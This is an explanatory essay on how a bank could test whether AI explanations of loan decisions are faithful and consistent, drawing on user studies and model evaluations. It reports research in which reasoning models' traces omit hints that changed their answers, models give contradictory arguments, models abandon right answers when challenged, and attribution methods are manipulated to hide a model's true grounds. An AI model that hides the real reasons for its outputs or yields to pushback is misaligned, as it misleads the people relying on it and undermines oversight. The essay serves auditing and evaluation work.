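*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) argues that a rational consumer who is unsure how good a news source is will rate it more highly when its reports fit what she already expected. It shows that media firms therefore have a reason to build a reputation for quality by slanting their reports towards their customers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off. So even a reader who correctly treats agreement as evidence of quality can give the source an incentive to mislead her.

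A company that sells loan software has a similar incentive to give officers reasons they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence of the truth. For a loan officer, that evidence would be repayment records, which arrive late.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful if the model learned from the bank's own past decisions, because it may have learned the officers' mistakes. Suppose an unsound system is wrong on the 20% of files that the officer gets wrong, and on another 20% of all files that she gets right. It is still right on 60% of files, but it agrees with her on 80%. A sound system with independent errors would agree with her on only 74%, so agreement should now slightly lower her confidence that the system is sound, to 58%.

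These calculations are about predictions. Agreement about reasons could be stronger evidence, because an explanation can list many different inputs and is less likely to match the officer's view by luck. But a match on low income is weaker evidence, because almost everyone expects low income to matter and a developer could add it to any refusal. The officer learns more if the explanation includes something she had noticed herself and few people would think to list, such as a two-month gap between jobs.

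### Consistent explanations that leave out the real reason

An explanation can pass all these tests of consistency and still be unfaithful. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcodes, while a separate text generator writes "low income and a weak credit score" for every refusal. The reasons never vary, and the officer finds them sensible. But neither fact is evidence about whether the model uses postcodes, because the generator would write the same words either way.

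Researchers can detect such omissions in reasoning traces by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested its own model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 this way. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39%.

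*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time, so only comparing the two traces could reveal the problem. The researchers reported such behaviour at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

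Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself in one experiment, but left out the hint about three quarters of the time in the other. The tasks differed, and newer models have replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so these rates may not hold for a model a bank would use today. Still, the results together are a good reason not to treat a lack of contradictions as a sign of faithfulness.

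A similar calculation shows that when a trace doesn't mention a factor, this is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the postcode influenced a language model's verdict, and then reads a trace that doesn't mention it. If traces mention such an influence only 25% of the time, and never mention one that wasn't there, her estimate should fall only to 24%. Nine more traces that omit the postcode may add very little, because a model that omits it once will probably omit it again. The bank would learn more by changing only the postcode and running each version of the file several times. If the verdict reliably changes while the traces still give income as the reason, the traces are omitting the postcode's influence.

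## Testing whether readers notice contradictions

Changing an applicant's postcode and running her file again takes time and access to the model. A contradiction in an explanation should be much easier to find, because a loan officer can spot it without opening the file.

People do catch language models contradicting themselves. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) quotes a student who complained that a model kept jumping from one pin number to another. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which analyses students' chats with ChatGPT, notes that the students often catch wrong or contradictory answers and object. But people can't report contradictions they missed, so to measure how often that happens, researchers have to know in advance where the contradictions are.

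### Contradictions inside one explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. They were about as confident in those nine answers (6.15 out of 7) as in the right answers they accepted (5.97). People who noticed a contradiction often investigated further. One person asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

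The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. Half of the system's answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The last three columns of the table are derived from the first two.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right | *d′* | Criterion *c* |
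|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative *d′* means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This is expected because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. They conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the exam study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. In signal detection terms, explanations mainly made people readier to agree. People also got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference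 between the increases for right and wrong answers.

The researchers also checked the explanations for contradictions and found them in three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers and in none of the 12 explanations of right ones. In one case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. In another, the answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

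People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, even though the text contained what they needed to refute the answer. They agreed 83.3% of the time when the explanation didn't contradict itself, and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. A contradictory explanation was therefore roughly as persuasive as no explanation.

The difference between 69.7% and 83.3% may not be due to the contradictions. They affected only three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those three less believable even without them. A fairer comparison would use the same three questions with the contradictions removed. The contradictions also revealed the right answer, so people may have rejected the wrong answer because they had seen a better one. A contradiction about an incidental detail might have had less effect.

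Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoided the first problem in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They gave 604 people the same kind of task, but wrote four versions of the response to each question, right or wrong and with or without a contradiction, and assigned them at random. For example, people read in one response that they could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned. People who had first watched a five-minute video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on contradictory responses.

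The video didn't necessarily make them better judges, because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers in this experiment and so couldn't help identify the wrong ones. Contradictions may be more helpful in ordinary use. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) found that when language models classified texts wrongly, their explanations cited more words that pointed to a different category. Kim and colleagues found contradictions only in explanations of wrong answers, but they had prompted ChatGPT to explain why those answers were correct, which may itself produce contradictions.

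### What sources added

Sources helped people more than explanations did. They raised *d′* from −0.33 to 0.15 and hardly changed the criterion, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

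The sources were all real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. Some participants said that links alone made answers more credible. Adding an explanation to the sources also raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

A bank could link each reason in an explanation to the line in the applicant's file that supports it. The loan officer could then check, for example, whether the applicant missed a payment in March, but not whether the applicant will default.

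### Why omissions are harder to catch

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some people saw reasoning with no planted errors, while the others saw reasoning that left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Everyone said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

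| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | *d′* | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice an omission they have to know what a complete explanation would contain. If a summary of an applicant's finances leaves out a missed payment, for example, it may still read well, and the loan officer will notice the gap only if she has read the file or knows to look for a payment history. To spot invented details, readers also have to compare the explanation with the original material, which Park and colleagues' participants had in front of them.

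Readers also fill in missing steps without noticing. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought an omitted step too obvious to mention, so failing to flag an omission was not necessarily a lapse of attention.

AI models had the same difficulty. In one test with repeated runs, they caught every contradiction but only 28.4% of omissions. The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79%, and the rate of false alarms on error-free reasoning stayed at 20%. When they told it to look for missing premises, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Loan officers might also do better with a list of what every explanation should cover, such as income, debts and payment history. But Park and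 colleagues did not test this on people, and the bank would have to watch for false alarms.

The 69.0% figure for contradictions looks much better than Kim and colleagues' result, but the two experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with an answer, while Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Park and colleagues consider their question a test of spontaneous scrutiny, but it prompts people to look for errors. Nobody asks a loan officer that question about every file, so she would probably notice fewer contradictions at work.

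### How the verdict and the tone affect scrutiny

People's trust in the system closely followed their agreement with its verdict (*r* = 0.82). Some of that correlation may arise because people gave both ratings one after the other on the same scale. People who failed to flag a planted error reported nearly as much trust as those who saw reasoning without one (3.12 against 3.23), while those who flagged an error reported much less (1.99).

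Noticing an error may lower trust, but disliking the verdict may also make people say that the reasoning contains an error. When the verdict matched the answer in the researchers' set of moral scenarios, only 4% of people flagged clean reasoning and 55% flagged contradictions. When it didn't match, the figures were 27% and 82%. People were therefore readier to report an error when the verdict didn't match, but no better at telling contradictory reasoning from clean reasoning (*d′* was about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for matching verdicts).

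Some of those false alarms may be reasonable, since reasoning that leads to a bad verdict can seem mistaken even if each step is sound. Still, the pattern fits the student-dropout experiment, in which people spent less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. A loan officer who agrees with a prediction may overlook a contradiction she would have caught in an explanation of the opposite prediction.

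Confident wording may make errors harder to notice too. Several students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* said that a model's confidence could mislead users into believing its answers. Park and colleagues tested this by changing a few words in the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "seems" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one. People reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70.

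Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include people who saw reasoning without errors, for whom reporting one was a mistake. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. To tell whether it made them worse at finding errors, the researchers would have to compare false alarms on error-free reasoning across the three tones.

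### Conflicting answers side by side

A system can also reveal a contradiction by showing two or more of its answers together. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with 252 people and one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? After answering, people read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, with similar supporting details.

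People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI's abilities and were less likely to adopt its answer. When the passages agreed with each other, 54 of the 57 people who had first given a different answer switched to the AI's. Nineteen of those 57 had been right at first, and 18 of those 19 switched to the wrong answer.

People switched to the majority answer less often when three passages conflicted. They were about as likely to switch when that answer was right (27 of 38 people) as when it was wrong (11 of 16). The conflict seems to have made people more cautious without helping them tell which answer was right, although the numbers are small. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already knew, while others went with the majority.

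Lee and colleagues also report that conflicting passages improved comprehension. The unadjusted scores were similar, and the improvement appeared only after they adjusted for factors such as how many passages were right and whether a right one came first. It appeared with two passages but not with three. The main question was also part of a reading test, so some people may have repeated a passage's answer without believing it.

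A bank that used a language model could run each file through it twice and show the officer both explanations. If they differed, she would know to look more closely, but agreement should reassure her very little, since models usually repeat their mistakes. Comparing explanations given months apart is harder because she has to remember the first one.

### Planting contradictions in a user test

The bank could adapt Park and colleagues' method to find out whether its officers notice contradictions.

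1. Use the same mix of old loan files as in the bank's earlier test. Have two people independently check that the written explanations are free of errors.
2. Pick a sentence that the verdict depends on and change the explanation so that another sentence denies it. Keep the other changes as small as possible. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes some realistic errors to copy, such as giving different dates for the same event or reversing a comparison partway through.
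3. Keep a clean version of each explanation and randomly assign which version each officer sees. This prevents the problem in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where only certain questions had contradictions.
4. Have two people check the edited versions for unintended errors. When Park and colleagues did this with 120 explanations, they confirmed the intended error in 95.8% and found an additional one in 3.3%.
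5. Ask the officer to decide on the loan before mentioning errors. Then ask whether anything in the explanation was wrong, and have her mark the sentence.

For comparison, the bank could plant other errors in the same explanation. The table shows how little the wording has to change.

| Version | Explanation | What the officer needs to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Her income covers the repayments twice over. She missed a payment in March but made it up within a week. She is unlikely to default. | – |
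| Contradiction | Her income covers the repayments twice over. She missed a payment in March but made it up within a week. Although the repayments exceed her income, she is unlikely to default. | The explanation alone |
| Omission | Her income covers the repayments twice over. She is unlikely to default. | The file, or the knowledge that payment history matters |
| Invented detail | Her income covers the repayments twice over. She missed a payment in March but made it up within a week. She owns her home outright. She is unlikely to default. | The file |

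An officer who finds one contradiction will probably start looking for more. Park and colleagues avoided this by showing each person a single example, but a bank may have too few officers for that. It could save the questions about errors until the end of the session, though officers would then have to remember what they read. Alternatively, it could ask about errors after every file and analyse each officer's first file separately.

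### Interpreting a low detection rate

Suppose officers flag 35% of the contradictory explanations and 15% of the clean ones. Some of the 35% are probably false alarms that happened to fall on a contradictory explanation. If officers who notice nothing still report an error 15% of the time, the share who really noticed the contradiction is

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 24\%$$

The same correction would lower Park and colleagues' figures to about 63% for contradictions and 28% for omissions. The correction is rough, because it assumes that people either notice an error or guess. Having officers mark the sentence is a better test of whether they saw the contradiction.

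If detection is low, the bank can't count on its officers to find errors in explanations, even those they could catch just by reading. But they may still reject bad predictions, because an officer may have skipped the explanation and judged the applicant from the file, which could be a better use of her time. The bank should therefore also compare how often officers accept wrong predictions when the explanation is contradictory and when it isn't.

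An officer may also notice a contradiction and dismiss it as a slip. One of Lee and colleagues' participants noticed that the answers conflicted but thought the reasoning behind them seemed sound. Or the officer may miss a contradiction because it is too subtle, especially in a long or technical explanation. Including a few obvious contradictions would help show whether subtlety is the problem. If officers catch those and miss the subtle ones, the bank could shorten its explanations. If they miss the obvious ones too, they are probably not reading the explanations.

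## Finding out why an explanation changed

The bank can store its explanations instead of relying on officers to remember them. Suppose its records show that yesterday the system predicted that an applicant would default and listed her credit score and income as the reasons. Today it makes the same prediction from the same file, but lists her credit score and the state she lives in.

If a bank refuses a loan, US law requires it to give the actual reasons, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a creditor could otherwise refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason instead. Where a person lives can stand in for such a characteristic, so the bank can't just pick the list of reasons it prefers.

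Both lists may be right if they describe different models, or both may be wrong. The bank should first check its logs for ordinary causes, such as a corrected salary or a software update. Then it should rerun the case, changing one thing at a time.

### Measuring the change

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations disagree, and turned the answers into measures. One of these is feature agreement, which for the top *k* features of explanations *A* and *B* is:

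$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter. It counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in \text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B) : \text{rank}_A(s) = \text{rank}_B(s)\}|}{k}$$

The lists {credit score, income} and {credit score, state of address} share one of two features, so their feature agreement is 0.5. Their rank agreement is also 0.5, because credit score comes first in both. If the second list had been income and then credit score, feature agreement would be 1 and rank agreement 0. Krishna and colleagues also define sign agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy push towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in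 another.

Some agreement is due to chance. Two random lists of *k* features out of *d* share, on average, a fraction *k*/*d* of their features. For the loan, with two reasons out of ten inputs, that is 0.2. One of Krishna and colleagues' main examples compares the top five of seven features, where agreement can't fall below 0.6 and random lists would average 0.71. A feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance in that example but well above it for the loan.

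### Rerunning the explanation method on the same model

SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values, can give different reasons for the same prediction. It estimates how much an applicant's income contributed by comparing predictions that use that income with predictions that treat it as absent. The model needs a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a sample of other people. A different sample gives slightly different contributions. If income and state of address contribute almost equally, the sample can determine which one is listed as a reason.

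The bank can isolate this cause by keeping yesterday's model and the applicant's file fixed and rerunning only the explanation method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with several data sets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. In an extreme example from a German credit data set, two runs on the same refusal shared none of their top three reasons. With the same kind of neural network, the leading reason kept its place in about 96% of runs on that data set, but in only 70% of runs on a larger set of borrowers called Give Me Some Credit. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions made with high confidence.

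Suppose the bank reruns its method on yesterday's model and the resulting lists have an average agreement of only 0.8. Yesterday's and today's lists have an agreement of 0.5, which is 0.5 short of perfect. Randomness in the method accounts for 0.2 of that gap, so 0.3, or 60% of it, remains to be explained.

This subtraction works for averages but can mislead about a single pair of lists. Two lists of two reasons can only have an agreement score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If credit score always makes the list, an average of 0.8 means that 60% of pairs match completely and 40% differ in the other reason. The bank would see a change as large as today's in 40% of comparisons even if the model had not changed.

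A better test is to run the method many times on both models. Let *W* be the average agreement between two runs on the same model, and *B* the average agreement between a run on the old model and a run on the new one. If *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of runs in which input *i* makes the list for the old and new models, then

$$\frac{W_{\text{old}} + W_{\text{new}}}{2} - B = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

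The result is zero only if every input appears in the list equally often for both models. If both *W*s are 0.8 and *B* is 0.5, the result is 0.3, as before. But if the method's agreement with itself is only 0.6 on the new model, 0.2 remains to be explained.

The test takes little compute for one applicant. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once each, or about ten seconds per prediction.

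A steadier method can give different reasons from those based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with averages of similar people, which made repeated runs agree much more. But with a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three reasons differed from those based on the full data by more than a randomised baseline in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. A contribution depends on whom SHAP compares the applicant with, so using averages measured something slightly different. For the same reason, the explanation can change when the bank updates its comparison sample, even if the model and the applicant's file stay the same.

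### Checking whether the bank replaced the method

If the bank has switched from LIME to SHAP, it should run both on the same saved model and expect some disagreement. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, which generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on criminal-justice data with seven. The bank can't directly compare the numbers that LIME and SHAP give each feature, because LIME's are coefficients of a simple model that imitates the original and SHAP's are shares of the prediction.

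There is no agreed way to decide which explanation method is right. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Agreement between methods wouldn't show that they are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and a bank that buys such a model learns little from the agreement because the model was trained to produce it.

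### Swapping the model

Next, the bank should keep the method and the comparison sample fixed and run the applicant's file through the old and new models. If the two lists differ by more than lists from repeated runs do, the model's reasons have changed. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explanation method did on small data sets, and less on large ones. A bank with tens of thousands of files should therefore suspect the method first, though Hwang's test could not control all of SHAP's randomness.

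The explanations for a new model's decisions can differ from the old model's because borrowers have changed. If house prices have collapsed in one state, people there may now default more often. A model trained on recent loans will then give more weight to the state where an applicant lives, which could be an improvement.

But retraining can also change the reasons for a decision by chance, because many inputs carry overlapping information. If low earners are concentrated in a few states, a model can predict default almost equally well from income or from state. When many different models are about equally accurate, researchers call it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model among them.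 Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) found in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* that explanations from such models can be inconsistent and even contradictory.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined which random parts of training make networks' explanations differ. They trained pools of 100 neural networks, and in each pool varied the random starting weights, the order of the training data, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training, or all of these. They compared networks of similar accuracy that made the same prediction for the same input. On tabular data, the networks' top features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. The data described spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, so the size of the effect may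 differ for loans.

The effect of training randomness on explanations also depends on how many ways a model can get the right answer. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports almost perfectly stable explanations for a task in which a single word determined the class of each sentence. A loan file contains many more details that a model could rely on.

To separate the effect of new data from luck, the bank can retrain the model several times on the old data and several times on the new data, using a different random start each time. If the agreement score is 0.9 among the models trained on old data but 0.5 between those models and the ones trained on new data, the new data probably changed the reasons. If both scores are 0.6, luck is enough to explain the change. The bank should keep its tuning choices the same throughout, because they can also affect which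 features a model relies on, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) found in genetics.

Apicella and colleagues recommend recording each source of randomness separately so that others can reproduce a training run. The reasons given for a decision are then repeatable, but they are still arbitrary if a different random start would have produced different ones. A different start can also change the prediction. In one set of photographs, at least two networks from a pool of similar accuracy gave different predictions for up to about half the images. A single retraining is much less likely to change a particular prediction, because that figure counts every image on which any two networks differ. The applicant would still want to know whether a different start would have got her the loan.

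### Looking for changes among borrowers

If the model, explanation method and comparison sample stay fixed, the explanation of an old file stays the same even when the world changes. The reasons that officers see most often can still change, because different people apply. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an audit that separates the effect of new data from the effect of updating the model. One version trains a model on the first three months of transactions and uses it to explain every later month, so any change comes from the data. The other retrains the model each month, so changes can also come from the updates.

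Monitoring only a model's predictions can miss a change in the reasons behind them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers. At first, the first number is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 1 and 2, but later they swap ranges. The totals have the same distribution as before, but most of each total now comes from the first number instead of the second. Similarly, a bank's refusal rate could stay the same while the usual reason for refusal changed from debts to missed payments.

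An explanation can also stay the same when the inputs change. In *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk model had the same five most important features in 2017 and 2018, although the inputs had shifted since the training period. This stability is only weak evidence that the model still works for current borrowers, because a fixed model keeps applying the rule it learned from earlier borrowers. The bank has to check recent repayments to find out whether the rule still works.

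### Comparing written explanations

A language model rarely words an explanation the same way twice, so the bank needs to know whether the reasons changed or only the wording. Counting shared words is not a reliable way to find out. "Her income covers the repayments" and "Her income never covers the repayments" share five of their six distinct words but mean opposite things. "She earns enough to pay the loan back" means much the same as the first sentence but shares only "the" with it.

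Instead, the bank can have two people who don't know which explanation came first list the reasons in each one and mark whether each reason counts for or against the applicant. The bank can then apply feature agreement and sign agreement to their lists. If the explanations give different numbers of reasons, it can divide the number of shared reasons by the number of distinct reasons across both explanations. For example, an explanation that repeats yesterday's two reasons and adds a third scores 2/3. A language model could do this for thousands of explanations, provided that people check a sample of its work.

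### Repeating the prompt

To see how much of a change is due to the model's random choice of words, the bank should send the original prompt again several times, each time in a new conversation. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT in *Unstable Intelligence*, asking ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false. In 2025, GPT-5 mini judged 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times and 13.9% incorrectly all ten times. Its verdict changed at least once for the other 13.2%.

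ChatGPT got about 73% of the hypotheses right every time. The news site SciTechDaily reported that it was consistent in only that share of cases, but its answers were also consistent on the hypotheses it always got wrong.

Answers were right 80% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when all ten were the same. When the ten varied, each was right only about 54% of the time, little better than chance. Variation was therefore a useful warning, though getting the same answer ten times was only slightly reassuring. The study tested only verdicts, so a bank would have to measure separately how often the reasons change while the verdict stays the same.

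### Repeating it with neutral wording

The officer may have caused the explanation to change by questioning it. Language models tend to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy, and may treat a skeptical question as a sign that the first answer was wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, separately, "You are wrong!"

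| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 93 (71%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 14 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 30 (23%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 14 (19%) |

The challenges also led each model to correct between 6 and 18 wrong answers. All four models now have successors, so these rates may be out of date.

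Saadat and Nemzer did not include a neutral second request, so some of the right answers might have changed anyway. But random variation alone should change about as many answers after one reply as after the other. It can't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost ten times as many right answers after one reply as after the other, or why GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

Their overall robustness score is less useful than these counts because it averages a model's accuracy before and after the challenge. A model that never changes its answers can score the same as one that changes as many right answers to wrong as wrong answers to right. After "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Llama 4 Scout (45.0 against 37.5), although it gave up a far larger share of its right answers.

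The bank can add the missing control by continuing from the same first answer in 40 copies of the conversation. It could ask "Please give your verdict and reasons again" in 20 copies and "Are you sure?" in the other 20. If the verdict changes in 2 of the neutral copies and 12 of the challenged ones, the challenge probably caused most of the changes. The officer's reply must not contain new facts. If she mentions that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, that would be a good reason for the verdict to change.

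### When the reasons should have changed but didn't

These checks begin only when somebody notices a change. If a separate text generator writes the same reasons for every refusal, feature agreement stays at 1 even after a retrained model starts to rely heavily on state of address. Feature attributions can also hide a change. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate models so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

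The bank should therefore test the model's behaviour after every update, even if its explanations look the same. It could take 500 old files, change only the state of address, and count how many predictions change with each model, old and new. If the count rises from 5 to 60 and the explanations still never mention the state, they fail to show that the model now relies on it more. The test can miss a model that gets the same information from another input, such as the postcode, so the bank should also change related inputs together.

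| Cause | What the checks show | What it implies for trust |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method is random | Reruns on the same model differ as much as the two explanations did | Trust in the model should stay the same, but no single list of reasons is dependable |
| The bank replaced the method or its comparison sample | The old and new versions give different reasons for the same model | Trust in the model should stay the same, but the bank needs evidence about which explanation is faithful |
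| Borrowers changed and the bank retrained the model | Models trained on old data agree with each other but not with models trained on new data | The new reasons may be better, and recent repayments can show whether the model deserves more trust |
| Retraining picked a different model of equal accuracy | Models trained on the same data disagree just as much | The model may be as accurate as before, but its reasons, and some of its decisions, are partly luck |
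| A language model sampled different text | The same prompt gives varying answers in new conversations | New wording doesn't matter, but varying reasons or verdicts should lower trust in each answer |
| The user's wording or pushback changed the answer | The answer survives neutral repeats but not a challenge | The new answer deserves no extra trust unless the user supplied new facts |
| The explanation stayed the same although the model's grounds changed | Changing an unmentioned input now changes many more predictions | The explanation is unfaithful, and its consistency should not earn any trust |

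## Anticipating how people react when explanations change

Those checks can take days, but the bank's officers will react to new reasons as soon as they see them. Suppose an officer has read "credit score and income" on most files since March and now keeps reading "credit score and state of address". She might conclude that the system has become unreliable, because it no longer works the way she thought it did, or that it has improved, because somebody has evidently been working on it.

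Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, considered two ways people might react when an AI system's explanations change. People dislike evidence that contradicts their picture of how something works, so a large change could lower their trust. But people also tend to expect an AI system to get better over time, so a large change could look like a large improvement.

### New reasons for the same predictions

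Wang and Yin hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to make 30 predictions each with a model's help. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and the two main reasons for it, and then made a final prediction. After the first 15 cases, they learned that the model was being updated, filled in a questionnaire, waited ten more seconds and carried on with the new model. The participants never found out which predictions were right.

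The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three new models. All three made the same predictions for the last 15 cases, but their explanations differed. In the high-similarity group, the new model's explanations matched those the old model would have produced, so feature agreement was 1. Agreement was 0.5 or 0.6 in the medium group and 0.1 or less in the low-similarity group.

In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. The researchers chose mushrooms because few people would have an opinion about reasons such as a smooth cap or closely spaced gills. The second experiment was about loan default. In a pilot study with 184 people, most considered the loan amount and the applicant's income and credit score relevant. Most considered the month of the loan, the applicant's state, and the month she opened her first credit account irrelevant.

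The loan experiment had two versions. In one, 394 people started with a model that gave irrelevant reasons. For example, it predicted that applicants would repay because they lived in California and had opened their first account in August. In the medium- and low-similarity groups, the update replaced some or all of these reasons with sensible ones. In the other version, 412 people started with a model that gave sensible reasons, and the update replaced them with irrelevant ones.

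The table compares the low-similarity group with the high-similarity group in each version. It shows the difference in how much people's ratings changed after the update, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Change in the reasons | Stated trust, everyone | Stated trust, people who understood the old model | Satisfaction, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensible | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) |
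| Less sensible | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

The two effects on stated trust among all participants point in opposite directions, though both intervals just include zero. They differ by about 0.47 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.13 to 0.81, so we can be fairly confident that people's trust depended on how sensible the new reasons sounded. With mushrooms, where people had little idea what was sensible, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably.

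The effects were larger among people who had correctly answered three questions about the old model's patterns. An effect of 0.52 means that the average person in one group gained more trust than about 70% of the other group. Participants answered the questions before they saw the new model, so the comparison between random groups is still fair, but those who answered correctly made up less than 30% of participants in each version. In the version where the reasons got worse, people who had understood the old model reliably reported a bigger change when the reasons were completely different, but participants as a whole did not.

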